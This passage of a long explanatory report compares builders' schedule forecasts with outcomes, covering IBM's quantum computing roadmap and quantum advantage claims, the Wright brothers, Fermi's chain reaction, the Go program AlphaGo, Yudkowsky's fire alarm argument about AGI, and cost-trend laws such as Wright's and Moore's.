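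IBM knew in 2020 that size was only part of the problem. In the post that announced its targets, it also highlighted a 27-qubit processor that had reached a "quantum volume" of 64, a score that takes errors into account. The score means roughly that the processor could handle random circuits six qubits wide and six layers deep, far from full use of its 27 qubits. IBM credited the result to better software, calibration and control rather than to more qubits.

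IBM nevertheless described Condor, its biggest chip, as "an inflection point" that would mark the company's ability to implement error correction. It also said Condor would be complex enough to explore potential quantum advantages, meaning problems that a quantum computer solves more efficiently than the best supercomputers. IBM planned to keep lowering the error rate of two-qubit gates on the way to Condor, but gave no figure. By May 2022, it was describing Osprey and Condor more modestly, as tests of the limits of single-chip processors.

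IBM unveiled Condor in December 2023 and said that it performed comparably to the 433-qubit Osprey. The company learned something about manufacturing from building Condor, which packed qubits 50 per cent more densely than before and had more than a mile of wiring inside one refrigerator. But IBM announced on the same day that future hardware would build on the 133-qubit Heron, whose performance was three to five times that of the 127-qubit Eagle.

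Condor therefore passed the specification test on the one point where IBM had given a number, but it did not become the inflection point. IBM had only called it complex enough to "explore potential" advantages, so its failure to demonstrate one is not strictly a missed target. If IBM had promised an advantage for 2023, and its later claim to have shown one in July 2026 is correct, the slip ratio would be about 1.8.

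### New specifications for old names

IBM's 2022 roadmap relied on linking chips because the company did not expect to build a large quantum computer on a single one. Popular Science's *IBM’s massive ‘Kookaburra’ quantum processor might land in 2025* describes the most ambitious link as a cable about a metre long inside the refrigerator. IBM warned that gates across such a link would be slower and less accurate, but most coverage led with the total number of qubits. insideHPC's *IBM Quantum Promises 4,000-Qubit Processor in 2025, Envisions ‘Quantum-Centric Supercomputing’* (2022) described that total as nearly four times the 1,121 qubits promised for 2023.

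In December 2023 IBM greatly scaled back its plans for Flamingo, Crossbill and Kookaburra. Each would now demonstrate one type of coupler, the component that connects qubits over a distance. In its post, IBM called this an extended roadmap and didn't mention 1,386 or 4,158 qubits. By April 2025 IBM had changed Kookaburra's specification again. A new chip called Loon would demonstrate the coupler previously assigned to Kookaburra, and Kookaburra would be a single module of the future fault-tolerant computer, with a logical processing unit and a quantum memory.

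Couplers turned out to be a hard part of the plan. Swayne notes in *IBM Announces Nighthawk And Latest Heron Are Now Available* that IBM first showed long-range couplers on experimental processors in 2024. In 2026 it joined two 120-qubit Nighthawk chips with four of these couplers. Dotson (2026) reports in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations* that they transferred quantum states with a fidelity of 99.4 per cent, against a target of 99.9 per cent, so the error was six times what was intended.

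In May 2022, IBM planned to build a linked system of 1,386 qubits. It now plans to link 1,040 qubits in 2027. If it does so at the end of that year, it will have taken 2.1 times as long as it planned in 2022 to build a system a quarter smaller.

### Counting gates

Gate count is a better measure than qubit count, because a machine can run a long circuit accurately only if its error rate is low or its users can compensate for the errors, which they can do only up to a point. At one error per 1,000 gates, about one run in 1,800 of a 7,500-gate circuit would be free of errors. IBM reached 7,500 gates with error mitigation, deliberately amplifying the noise and then working back to an estimate of the noise-free result. "Accurate" therefore refers to the final estimate, since most of the individual runs contain errors.

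IBM reached 7,500 gates with the second version of its Nighthawk processor, released in September 2026. NAND Research's *IBM Quantum Nighthawk r2* noted that this was ahead of IBM's end-of-year target and said that quantum vendors depend on the credibility of their schedules. The slip ratio, counted from April 2025, is about 0.8.

The roadmap had described a system of up to three linked modules with 360 qubits in total, but IBM reached 7,500 gates on a single 120-qubit chip. Each gate involves two qubits, so 7,500 gates amount to 125 per qubit on 120 qubits and about 42 on 360. The larger system would have run a wider, shallower circuit, and IBM would have had to solve more of the problem of linking modules first. Because the roadmap said "up to", IBM did not strictly break its promise, but a customer who had planned to use 360 qubits in 2026 would have had to wait.

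IBM called the 7,500 gates a major 2026 milestone on its roadmap and said that qubit count was not the most important thing about a quantum computer. It now judges its processors on scale, quality and speed. The new Nighthawk improved most on speed, running about 100,000 circuits a second against Heron's 4,000. The Quantum Insider's *IBM’s Nighthawk r2 Quantum Processor Targets a 25-Fold Increase in Circuit Speed* describes this as part of an industry-wide move away from qubit counts. Using several measures describes a computer more fairly than any single number, but it also gives the builder more choice about which improvement to put in the headline. IBM also announced a new total of 458 "physical quantum elements", which adds 218 couplers and 120 reset components to the 120 qubits.

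In November 2026 IBM announced a third version with 520 qubits, designed for 10,000 gates. The 1,040-qubit system planned for 2027 will join two of these chips. In April 2025 the company planned to reach 1,080 qubits with nine smaller modules. Using two large chips looks sensible while the couplers are the weak point, because there are fewer chips to connect.

### Learning, or avoiding a miss

The favourable explanation for the revisions is that IBM learned from Condor. It built the chip it had promised, found that the chip performed about as well as one with fewer than half the qubits, and stopped pursuing size. IBM could have protected its record by making larger chips with mediocre qubits, but it chose a measure on which a poor chip scores badly. It has also left its 2020 and 2022 posts online, with a notice that its plans have since changed, so anyone can compare the original plans with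 what happened.

Other details suggest IBM was also avoiding a missed deadline. It withdrew the 1,386-qubit system about a year before it was due, and in 2026 the couplers were still below their target. IBM would very probably have missed the date, or met it with a machine that was hard to use. The company did not say it was giving up the larger systems, and keeping the names made the change easy to overlook. The lesson was also not entirely new, given what IBM had written in 2020 about the 27-qubit processor.

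IBM was probably right to change course. Building a 4,158-qubit machine just to keep its word would have wasted money and engineers' time. But IBM still didn't meet the target, and a record that leaves out every withdrawn target will look nearly perfect however well or badly the builder predicted its progress. The Human Genome Project also withdrew a target, on a smaller scale, when it dropped its goal for training scientists. In August 2026 IBM (2026) said that it was "systematically delivering against its quantum roadmap". That is a reasonable description of its progress so far on the targets of 2023 and 2025, but three of the four chips in the 2022 plan never appeared in the form it had promised.

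### Quantum advantage by the end of 2026

IBM's goal of quantum advantage depended on the performance of classical computers as well as its own machine. A quantum computer has an advantage only if classical computers can't match it, so a better classical program can undo an advantage that IBM has already announced.

IBM predicted that "the quantum community" would uncover the first quantum advantages by the end of 2026, so a rival's success would also make the forecast correct. In a November 2025 press release from the software company Algorithmiq, Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, set a stricter standard, saying that "rigorous scientific verification" would confirm the advantage by the same date.

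On 30 July 2026 IBM and its partners announced three demonstrations, and Gambetta said "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* defines an advantage as a computation that classical computing can't achieve alone and whose result researchers can rigorously validate. These two requirements are hard to meet together, because the obvious way to check a quantum computer is to repeat its calculation on a classical one.

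The experiment with the University of Chicago had the most direct solution. The researchers started with a circuit made of Clifford gates, which classical computers can simulate easily, and measured how accurately the processor ran it. They then added 468 T gates in places where their error checks would still work. The T gates made the circuit hard to simulate, while the checks let the researchers calculate a minimum accuracy for the result. They used 70 qubits for the calculation and 27 for the checks, and discarded every run in which a check found an error. According to PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026), they kept 2,051 of about 3.5 million runs, or one in 1,700, and collected them in 16.1 minutes. They could certify a fidelity of at least 0.284, where 1 is a perfect output.

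IBM (2026) said the task would take leading classical methods an infeasible amount of time. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) simulated it in 37.3 minutes on 256 graphics processors (GPUs), as described in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. The 70 qubits formed an open line. A straightforward simulation would follow all of them forward in time and keep track of 2⁷⁰ numbers. Manabe and colleagues instead worked along the line from one qubit to the next, and never had to hold more than 2³⁵ numbers at once. The circuit's T gates were meant to make it hard to simulate, but this method needs the same computing resources however many there are.

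In those 37.3 minutes they calculated exact probabilities for all 2,051 outputs. A classical program that only had to match the certified quality of the quantum samples could do less:

2,051 × 0.284 ≈ 583 calculations

Manabe and colleagues estimate that these would take 10.6 minutes on the same hardware, less than the quantum processor had needed.

IBM and its partners responded to a critic by openly changing the specification and making the task harder. The new version closes 64 qubits into a ring, with 73 layers of two-qubit gates and 314 T gates. Manabe and colleagues judge it beyond the practical reach of the exact methods they considered. But the original claim lasted only a few weeks, and the replacement has had only a few months of scrutiny.

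The other two experiments rest on different evidence, because neither team could compare its hardest results with a known answer. A team led by the Israeli company Qedma used up to 74 qubits to study a magnetic system under repeated pulses. The classical methods it tried became unreliable at the largest sizes. The team reproduced some of its 51-qubit results on quantum computers from another manufacturer, Quantinuum. Algorithmiq used 56 qubits to study how information spreads through a disordered material. IBM (2026) said that no classical method had reliably handled the full range of that problem in its eight months on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site where researchers can challenge such claims.

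Researchers using classical computers have a good record of challenging claims like these. Quantum Pirates, in *IBM Quantum advantage, Claude cracks HAWK PQC, AT&T and D-Wave, ZuriQ, Multiverse*, recalls that others reproduced IBM's 2023 experiment on a laptop within weeks, though the company had presented it as the start of an "era of utility". *Fast classical simulation of ‘Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models’* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulation of interacting electrons that had taken an IBM processor 166 seconds. One GPU could calculate one of the 7,260 quantities in 51 seconds, and 120 or fewer GPUs could calculate all of them in less time than the quantum processor.

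Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has often criticised exaggerated claims about quantum computing, writes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026) that the reality of quantum advantage is "no longer a live question", barring a theoretical breakthrough, although its usefulness is still an open one. He mentions the Qedma experiment in the same piece. In July he had argued that sampling experiments passed this point about two years earlier, citing machines built by Google and Quantinuum. If he is right, the first quantum advantage came before IBM predicted it would.

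In *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, Vellante (2026) describes the 2026 goal as "generally accepted as met". PostQuantum is more reserved, noting that the three papers offer different levels of evidence and that the tracker still listed them as candidates in July. It reports that Dominik Hangleiter of ETH Zurich interpreted the Qedma and Algorithmiq papers as claiming only that their results seem hard to simulate. Jens Eisert of the Free University of Berlin said that researchers become confident of advantage gradually, without a single threshold. The philosopher Amit Hagar had gone further in a preprint earlier that month, arguing that all but one of the main demonstrations on today's error-prone machines had failed within eighteen months. Aaronson replied that one of the classical methods Hagar relied on still takes exponentially longer as circuits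 get deeper.

The forecast has probably come true, at least if it is read loosely to cover the whole field. Gambetta's version is harder to judge because it depends heavily on what counts as rigorous verification, and one of IBM's three examples needed repairs within weeks. None of the three examples gives a company or laboratory a cheaper way to do work it already needs. Gambetta's next goal is to show an effect on industry by 2028, provided businesses and researchers collaborate.

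### The machine due in 2029

In 2020 IBM thought a fault-tolerant quantum computer was achievable within the coming decade. Since December 2023 its target has been a machine that runs 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits in 2029. This is the most stable large target it has set. It is also far beyond anything the company has built, requiring about 13,000 times as many gates as Nighthawk has run. Even with only one error per 100 million gates on average, about a third of such runs would finish without an error. Error mitigation isn't enough for programs of that size, so IBM needs working error correction.

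Some of the parts are early or on time. The decoder, which identifies errors from the error checks, has to keep up with the processor. Tom's Hardware reported that IBM's decoder could identify errors in under 480 nanoseconds, and that the company had reached this milestone a year ahead of schedule. IBM unveiled Loon in 2025 as planned, and in August 2026 it connected and cooled the first two modules of a refrigerator designed to hold hundreds of linked chips.

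Kookaburra was supposed to combine these parts in a single working module in 2026. By early December, with a few weeks left to meet the target, IBM had not announced that it was ready. In August and October the company said it was on course and repeated the 2029 date, but did not mention Kookaburra. A short delay would not rule out 2029, but the next step, joining two such modules, is due in 2027 and requires a working one.

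Outsiders will also check the result. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme to find out whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. It defines such a computer as one whose computations are worth more than they cost. The programme's first two stages covered only plans, and in the third, independent experts test the hardware. IBM (2026) announced in October that it had reached the third stage.

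## Builders who expected to take far longer: flight, nuclear energy and Go

IBM can name 2029 for its fault-tolerant computer because it knows which parts it has to build first. Builders who don't know that can only guess, and a few have guessed dates that were far too late. In the best-known case, Wilbur Wright later said that in 1901 he had thought people would not fly for fifty years. He and his brother Orville flew in December 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi thought in early 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and less than four years later he had one running.

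### What Wilbur Wright said

The fifty-year figure comes from a speech Wilbur gave at a banquet in Paris on 5 November 1908, when the Aéro-Club de France awarded him its gold medal. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright* confirms the banquet and the medal, and Marvin McFarland included the speech in his edition of *The papers of Wilbur and Orville Wright* (1953). In the version printed in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur admitted telling Orville in 1901 that it would take people another fifty years to fly, and said the shock of being so wrong had kept him from making predictions since.

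The wording varies between sources. Wilbur speaks of his "inability as a prophet" in that version and of his "impotence as a prophet" in the one on QuoteWise, a quotation site. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* gives two other forms of the prediction, one that people would fly some day but not within the brothers' lifetime, and another, which is how Orville remembered it, that they would not fly within a thousand years. Time prints the thousand years as Wilbur's own words. Wilbur was 34 in the summer of 1901, so "fifty years" and "not in our lifetime" mean roughly the same thing, and he presumably said a thousand years out of exasperation.

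All of this comes from Wilbur's recollection seven years afterwards, at a banquet in his honour, where exaggerating his mistake would have made a better story. His claim that he had given up forecasting was untrue. In January 1908, ten months before the banquet, he told his friend Octave Chanute, an engineer who also designed gliders, that he still held to a prediction about his rivals (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1908).

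The despair behind the remark is much easier to believe than the exact number of years, because the brothers nearly gave up the work that autumn.

### Why the 1901 glider disappointed them

The brothers designed their wings with a standard formula:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

Here k, known as Smeaton's coefficient, describes how hard moving air pushes on a surface. Engineers had used a value of 0.005 for almost 150 years. The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The Wrights took their values for it from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot.

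By this formula, their 1901 glider should have lifted its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a wind of 15 miles an hour. According to NASA, it could barely lift itself, even when they tilted it much more steeply than planned. It produced about a third of the predicted lift.

The brothers worked out that k should be about 0.0033, very close to the modern value of 0.00326. That explains part of the shortfall:

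0.0033 ÷ 0.005 = 0.66

With the right value of k, the formula predicts two-thirds of the lift it originally predicted. The glider produced one-third, which was only half of the corrected prediction. The main reason was that Lilienthal had measured wings with a different ratio of length to width from the Wrights', and this ratio affects lift. The wing curve he recommended was also inefficient.

The better value of k was already in print when Wilbur made his gloomy prediction, so he could have solved one of his two main problems by looking it up. That October, in the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he noted that the American scientist Samuel Langley had measured k at about 66 per cent of Smeaton's figure, and that the US Weather Bureau and another experimenter had found roughly the same.

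### From the wind tunnel to the first flight

Until then the Wrights had built and tested one glider a year. According to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, at this pace they might have needed several lifetimes to find a workable design. Wilbur's guess was therefore quite sensible for someone who expected to keep working the same way, but he didn't foresee a faster method.

The brothers first mounted a small model wing and a flat plate on a horizontal bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle and rode through Dayton, Ohio, to see which way it turned. The test showed that the wing gave too little lift but was too crude to measure how much. They then built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long and sixteen inches square with a fan at one end, and two balances to measure lift and drag. Between October and December 1901 they tried up to 200 small steel wings, which would have taken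 two centuries to test as full-sized gliders at one a year. They then chose 30 to 40 of the wings for careful measurement, changing one feature at a time.

The wind tunnel tests corrected Wilbur's errors as well as those of his predecessors. American Heritage's *The First To Fly* quotes him as "absolutely certain" on 6 October that Lilienthal's table was seriously wrong. By mid-December the brothers had found that the table was largely right and that the problem was how they had used it.

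The Wrights used the new data to build their 1902 glider with longer, narrower wings, and it had the lift they expected. It still tended to go out of control in steep turns until Orville thought of making the fixed tail movable. By late October they had made about 250 glides in two days and could fly in winds of 30 miles an hour. Fourteen months after Wilbur's despair, they had solved the problems of lift and control, which no one else had done.

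The brothers still needed an engine and propellers. In 1900 Wilbur had written to his father that once a machine was under proper control, "the motor problem will be quickly solved", and he was right. At least ten manufacturers had nothing suitable to offer, so the brothers and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built an engine themselves and had it running by May 1903. The brothers later claimed, in a letter that *The Wright Brothers* reproduces, that manufacturers could easily have built light enough motors fifty years earlier. Propellers were harder than they had expected, because existing designs were little better than windmills. The Wrights treated a propeller as a rotating wing and used their wind tunnel data to shape it.

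Their short-term estimates were now too optimistic. On 4 November 1903 Orville wrote in his diary that the machine was within half a day of completion. Then the propeller shafts failed and the sprockets slipped, and they weren't ready for a trial until 25 November. Rain and another cracked shaft delayed them further. Wilbur made the first attempt on 14 December but stalled. On 17 December they made four flights, the longest of which covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

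The slip ratio for the fifty-year guess is about 0.05, counting from August 1901. Few outsiders would have guessed better. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes a 1903 New York Times editorial that predicted flight would take one million to ten million years.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium atom. If the split released more neutrons, these might split more atoms in a chain reaction. Fermi had just moved from Italy to Columbia University in New York.

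The story of Fermi's doubts comes from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted the subject kept secret. In reminiscences published in 1968, after his death, Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi replied "ten per cent". Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if you might die of it.

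Like Wilbur's remark, Fermi's estimate comes from a private conversation that somebody wrote down long afterwards. He gave odds but no date. Events with a 10 per cent chance should happen about one time in ten, so this one happening doesn't show that his figure was unreasonable.

His published work is firmer evidence, and it shows that the doubt was brief. By March 1939 two groups at Columbia, one of them Fermi's, had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, about two at a time. In July he, Szilard and Herbert Anderson sent the *Physical Review* a paper reporting about 1.5 new neutrons for each slow neutron that uranium absorbs. They concluded that a chain reaction would work if they could slow the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, without losing too many.

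Physicists write the condition with a number called k, unrelated to Smeaton's, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the one before. The reaction keeps going if k is at least 1. Roughly,

k = 1.5 × share of neutrons that survive to be absorbed by uranium

so at least two-thirds had to survive. That depended on finding a material that would slow neutrons without swallowing them. Fermi and Anderson measured graphite in 1940 and found that it would do if it was pure enough. In Germany Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in 1941, probably with impure graphite, and got the opposite answer, which helped turn the German project towards scarce heavy water.

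Fermi then measured k itself in stacks of graphite and uranium that were too small to sustain a reaction. According to Henry Smyth's official 1945 history for the US government, the first large stack, in 1941, implied a k of 0.87 for a stack of unlimited size, and purer materials raised the figure to 1.007 in the summer of 1942. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team ran the first reactor, at about half a watt, under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field.

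Almost a year earlier, in January 1942, Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work, had promised a chain reaction by January 1943. He later recalled that Ernest Lawrence, who was working in California on a different route to a bomb, had bet him a cigar that he would fail. If we take the deadline as the end of January 1943, Compton's slip ratio is 0.84.

### Dates for the bomb

The people planning the atomic bomb gave many dates, most of them too early.

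| When | Who | Forecast or target | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee, British government scientists | material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | 1.6 |
| November 1941 | Compton's committee at the US National Academy of Sciences | bombs within three or four years | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| January 1942 | Compton | a bomb by January 1945 | 1.15 |
| March 1942 | Vannevar Bush, head of American war research | a bomb possible in 1944 | 1.2 |
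| December 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | first uranium bomb about 1 August 1945 | 1.0 |

The ratios for Compton and Bush run to the first test explosion, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

Groves gave his date in a memorandum to the army's chief of staff on 30 December 1944. It was for a bomb that worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. The physics was simple enough for him to say that the bomb needed no full-scale test. The main task left was to produce enough of the rare form of uranium it used. He could estimate how long that would take from the output of factories already working or nearly finished, much as the genome centres could estimate their remaining time by dividing the bases left by the number they read each year. Crews had the bomb ready on 31 July 1945. Bad weather over Japan delayed its use until 6 August, when it destroyed Hiroshima.

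Groves was less sure about the project's other design. In July 1944, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bombs, established that plutonium from reactors would go off too soon in a gun-type bomb. They would have to crush it with explosives from all sides, a method called implosion. Groves wrote in December that "scientific difficulties" had ended his hopes of an implosion bomb by late spring. He now expected enough material for one in the latter part of July, with the force of about 500 tons of TNT. The test took place in July, close to his date, and released the equivalent of about 20,000 tons, 40 times his estimate.

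### Ten years for Go

Go is a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. Strong Go programs took longer to build than strong chess programs because Go offers more moves and nobody could write a good rule for judging who was ahead. In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom partly got around this with a method he named Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays thousands of quick games from the current position to the end, counts the wins and spends more time on the moves that do well.

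In March 2014 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda, but only with a four-stone head start. That spring Alan Levinovitz, writing for *Wired*, asked Coulom when a computer would beat a top professional without a head start. Coulom guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1. The slip ratio for Coulom's guess is 0.18.

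Coulom lacked a good way for a program to judge a position. In December 2014 researchers from Toronto and Google reported that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, could predict an expert's next move 55 per cent of the time. DeepMind trained one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win, and combined them with Coulom's tree search. It also used far more computing power than he had.

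Unlike Wright and Fermi, who misjudged work they then did themselves, Coulom misjudged what a different and much richer team would do. His guess is the best documented of the three because only his appeared in print before the event.

### Before and after the decisive unknown

Each of these projects depended on a question that nobody could answer at first. The Wrights needed to know which wings would lift them, Fermi whether enough neutrons would survive to sustain a chain reaction, and Coulom whether a program could learn to judge a Go position. Builders' estimates can be badly wrong in either direction until they answer the decisive question. The estimates tend to improve afterwards, because most of the remaining work is similar to work somebody has done before.

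French aviators were too optimistic. Around the end of 1905, several of them predicted that France would surpass the Wrights within three months. Wilbur noted with some pleasure in his letter of January 1908 that two years later they still had not, which makes the slip ratio at least 8. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly* reports that no European stayed in the air for a minute until November 1907. By October 1905 the Wrights could fly in circles for half an hour. The French had engines and money but had not worked out how to control an aeroplane, and they apparently didn't realise how much that mattered.

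The November 1941 estimate for the bomb is a counterexample. Compton's committee predicted three or four years when nobody had achieved a chain reaction and k was still below 1, and the bomb took 3.7 years. The committee may have been lucky, but it also had several independent routes to a bomb, so the date did not have to depend on any single unanswered question. The uranium route, for example, did not need a chain reaction in a reactor.

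Knowing that a technology works also doesn't guarantee good estimates of what follows. Pfizer knew in November 2020 that its vaccine worked, but still had to halve its production target for the year. Wilbur is a harder case, because by January 1908 he understood flight better than anyone else. That month he was defending his prediction that rivals would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Twelve days later Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre near Paris, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel.

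Wilbur could defend his prediction by pointing to the word "independently". French builders had been copying the 1902 glider from Chanute's descriptions since 1904, and from August 1908 they could watch Wilbur fly. But if their work doesn't count as independent, the prediction could hardly fail. If he meant that the brothers had five years before serious competition, he was again too pessimistic about other people's progress. Builders who have solved a hard problem may be tempted to assume that everyone else will find it as hard.

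The pattern is also weak because the decisive unknown is easy to pick out afterwards. Fermi and Szilard named theirs in advance, and Go programmers had complained for years about the difficulty of judging positions, but the Wrights thought in 1900 that control was the main obstacle, and the shortfall in lift surprised them. A builder who feels sure that only routine work remains may not have met the next difficulty yet.

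### The fire alarm argument

Wright and Fermi are known as forecasters partly because of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. He was responding to people who thought it was too early to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

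Yudkowsky starts from a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in forms. Most people who were alone reported the smoke, but most of those sitting with others who ignored it stayed where they were. He concludes that a fire alarm both warns people of a fire and lets them know that everyone else has been warned, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is near.

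Yudkowsky cites Wright and Fermi as evidence that experts won't warn us that AGI is near either. He writes that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. If so, a leading researcher's feeling that AGI is far off tells us little about when it will come, since Wilbur felt the same about flight two years before he flew.

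Both examples are too weak to support this argument. Yudkowsky says Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction was impossible, which treats a remembered "ten per cent" as a firm judgement. He also believed that Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years away, but admitted that he had lost the source. Without that second remark, the example doesn't show Fermi predicting that anything was decades away.

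A more general objection is that people repeat these stories because they are surprising, and rarely mention the many inventors who predicted two years and took six. Even if only one inventor in a hundred overestimated the time needed as badly as Wilbur did, a century of invention would produce plenty of such stories. In the German and Austrian surveys that Tichy studied, top-rated experts tended to be too optimistic, so Wilbur's kind of mistake is probably less common. Some pessimists, however, must be missing from the record because they gave up. Wilbur nearly did in 1901, and if he had, his guess would have looked reasonable for years. But nobody has counted such people, and there would have to be many of them to reverse the general tendency.

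The objection succeeds against Yudkowsky's "very often", because he gives no count of cases to support it. But a few genuine cases are enough to support the weaker claim that success can come within a few years even when a builder feels it is decades away. Coulom's case, which Yudkowsky could have used, is better evidence for this than Fermi's.

The same histories also suggest that some people close to the work can tell when success is near. The Wrights knew by the end of 1902 that they had a controllable machine with enough lift, a year before their first powered flight. Fermi's team watched k, the neutron multiplication factor, climb for more than a year towards 1, the value needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Very few others had this warning, because the Wrights worked on a remote beach and told almost no one, and the government kept the reactor secret until 1945.

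## How reliably steady trends predict dates

Fermi's team could measure k repeatedly, and they knew it had to reach 1. When a number like that improves at a steady rate, a builder can extend the trend to predict a date, much as Moore did in 1965. Researchers have since tested this method on dozens of technologies. Costs do tend to follow trends, but the predicted dates are much less precise than the smooth curves suggest.

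### Two laws of falling cost

Moore's law, in its general form, is that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost now × (1 − yearly fall)^t

A measure of performance can rise by a constant percentage in the same way. Wright's law replaces the calendar with output. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost falls by a constant percentage:

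cost after d doublings = cost now × (1 − fall per doubling)^d

Under Wright's law, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright, an American engineer, proposed the law in 1936 based on the costs of building aeroplanes. Solar panels fit it well. According to Our World in Data, for more than four decades their price fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of the world's installed capacity.

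If output grows at a steady rate, the two laws give the same answer. Way, Ives and colleagues found in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2021) that the supply of solar energy grew by 44 per cent a year for 30 years. That is a doubling every 1.9 years, so a 20 per cent fall per doubling is a fall of about 11 per cent a year.

Builders can bring the date forward by making more if prices follow Wright's law, but not if they follow Moore's law, under which prices depend only on time. The price of solar panels falls to a third of its starting level after almost five doublings of cumulative output, which takes a little over nine years if output grows by 44 per cent a year and about fifteen if it grows by 25 per cent.

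To get a date from Wright's law, a forecaster therefore has to predict output first, and output can be erratic. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), find that countries add wind and solar power at a fairly steady pace for long periods, with occasional spurts. The forecaster also has to decide which output to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Experience with one type of electrolyser may or may not make the other types cheaper. Different reasonable assumptions about this give quite different cost forecasts, even if costs fall by the same percentage with each doubling.

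### Forecasting from past data only

A formula that fits old data closely can still forecast badly, so a fair test must hide the later data. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted each formula to the data available by some past year, forecast the later costs and compared these forecasts with the actual costs. They did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

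Nagy and colleagues tried six formulas. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A more elaborate formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports that Wright's law was only slightly better than Moore's, and that the two laws' errors were similar in size and nearly always in the same direction. Output had grown steadily for most of the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied, so their data could not show which law would hold if that growth suddenly sped up.

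Forecast errors grew with the horizon, the number of years between making a forecast and the date it refers to. Nagy and colleagues measured each error on a logarithmic scale and found that its square root grew by about 0.025 for each year of the horizon. Using data ending in 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, a factor of about five either way.

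Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out to say in advance how large such errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + trend + random shock

In this model the effects of a shock last. If a shortage makes a product 10 per cent dearer, future costs start from the higher level, and nothing pulls them back to the old line. (Nagy and colleagues had instead extended the fitted line itself. That worked well for solar panels at first, because a silicon shortage had pushed prices above their long-run curve, and by the end of 2010 they were almost back on it.)

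The random walk gives a rule for how the error grows:

expected squared error ≈ shock² × (h + h² ÷ m)

"Shock" is the typical size of one year's surprise, h is the horizon in years, and m is the number of yearly changes used to measure the trend. The h in the brackets comes from new surprises accumulating each year. The h² ÷ m comes from measuring the trend from a limited record, because any error in the trend is repeated in every year of the forecast.

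Farmer and Lafond checked the rule with about 6,400 forecasts for 53 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead and each based on only the five latest yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Surprises tend to carry over from one year to the next, and adding this to the model made its predictions match the errors well. The match is partly due to Farmer and Lafond choosing the strength of the carry-over that fit best, though they used the same value for every technology and horizon.

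The way Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a date. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They made this choice using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. The error rule may well hold for the 13 too, but a builder who had promised cheap nuclear power by a certain year would not have delivered it. Farmer and Lafond mention that experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

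### From an error in cost to an error in the date

If a cost follows its trend exactly, the wait for a target is

years to wait = ln(cost now ÷ target cost) ÷ yearly fall in log cost

where ln is the natural logarithm. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and the logarithm of their price had been falling by 0.10 a year, or about 10 per cent. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much and never got cheaper. Panels would catch up after

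ln(3) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 11 years

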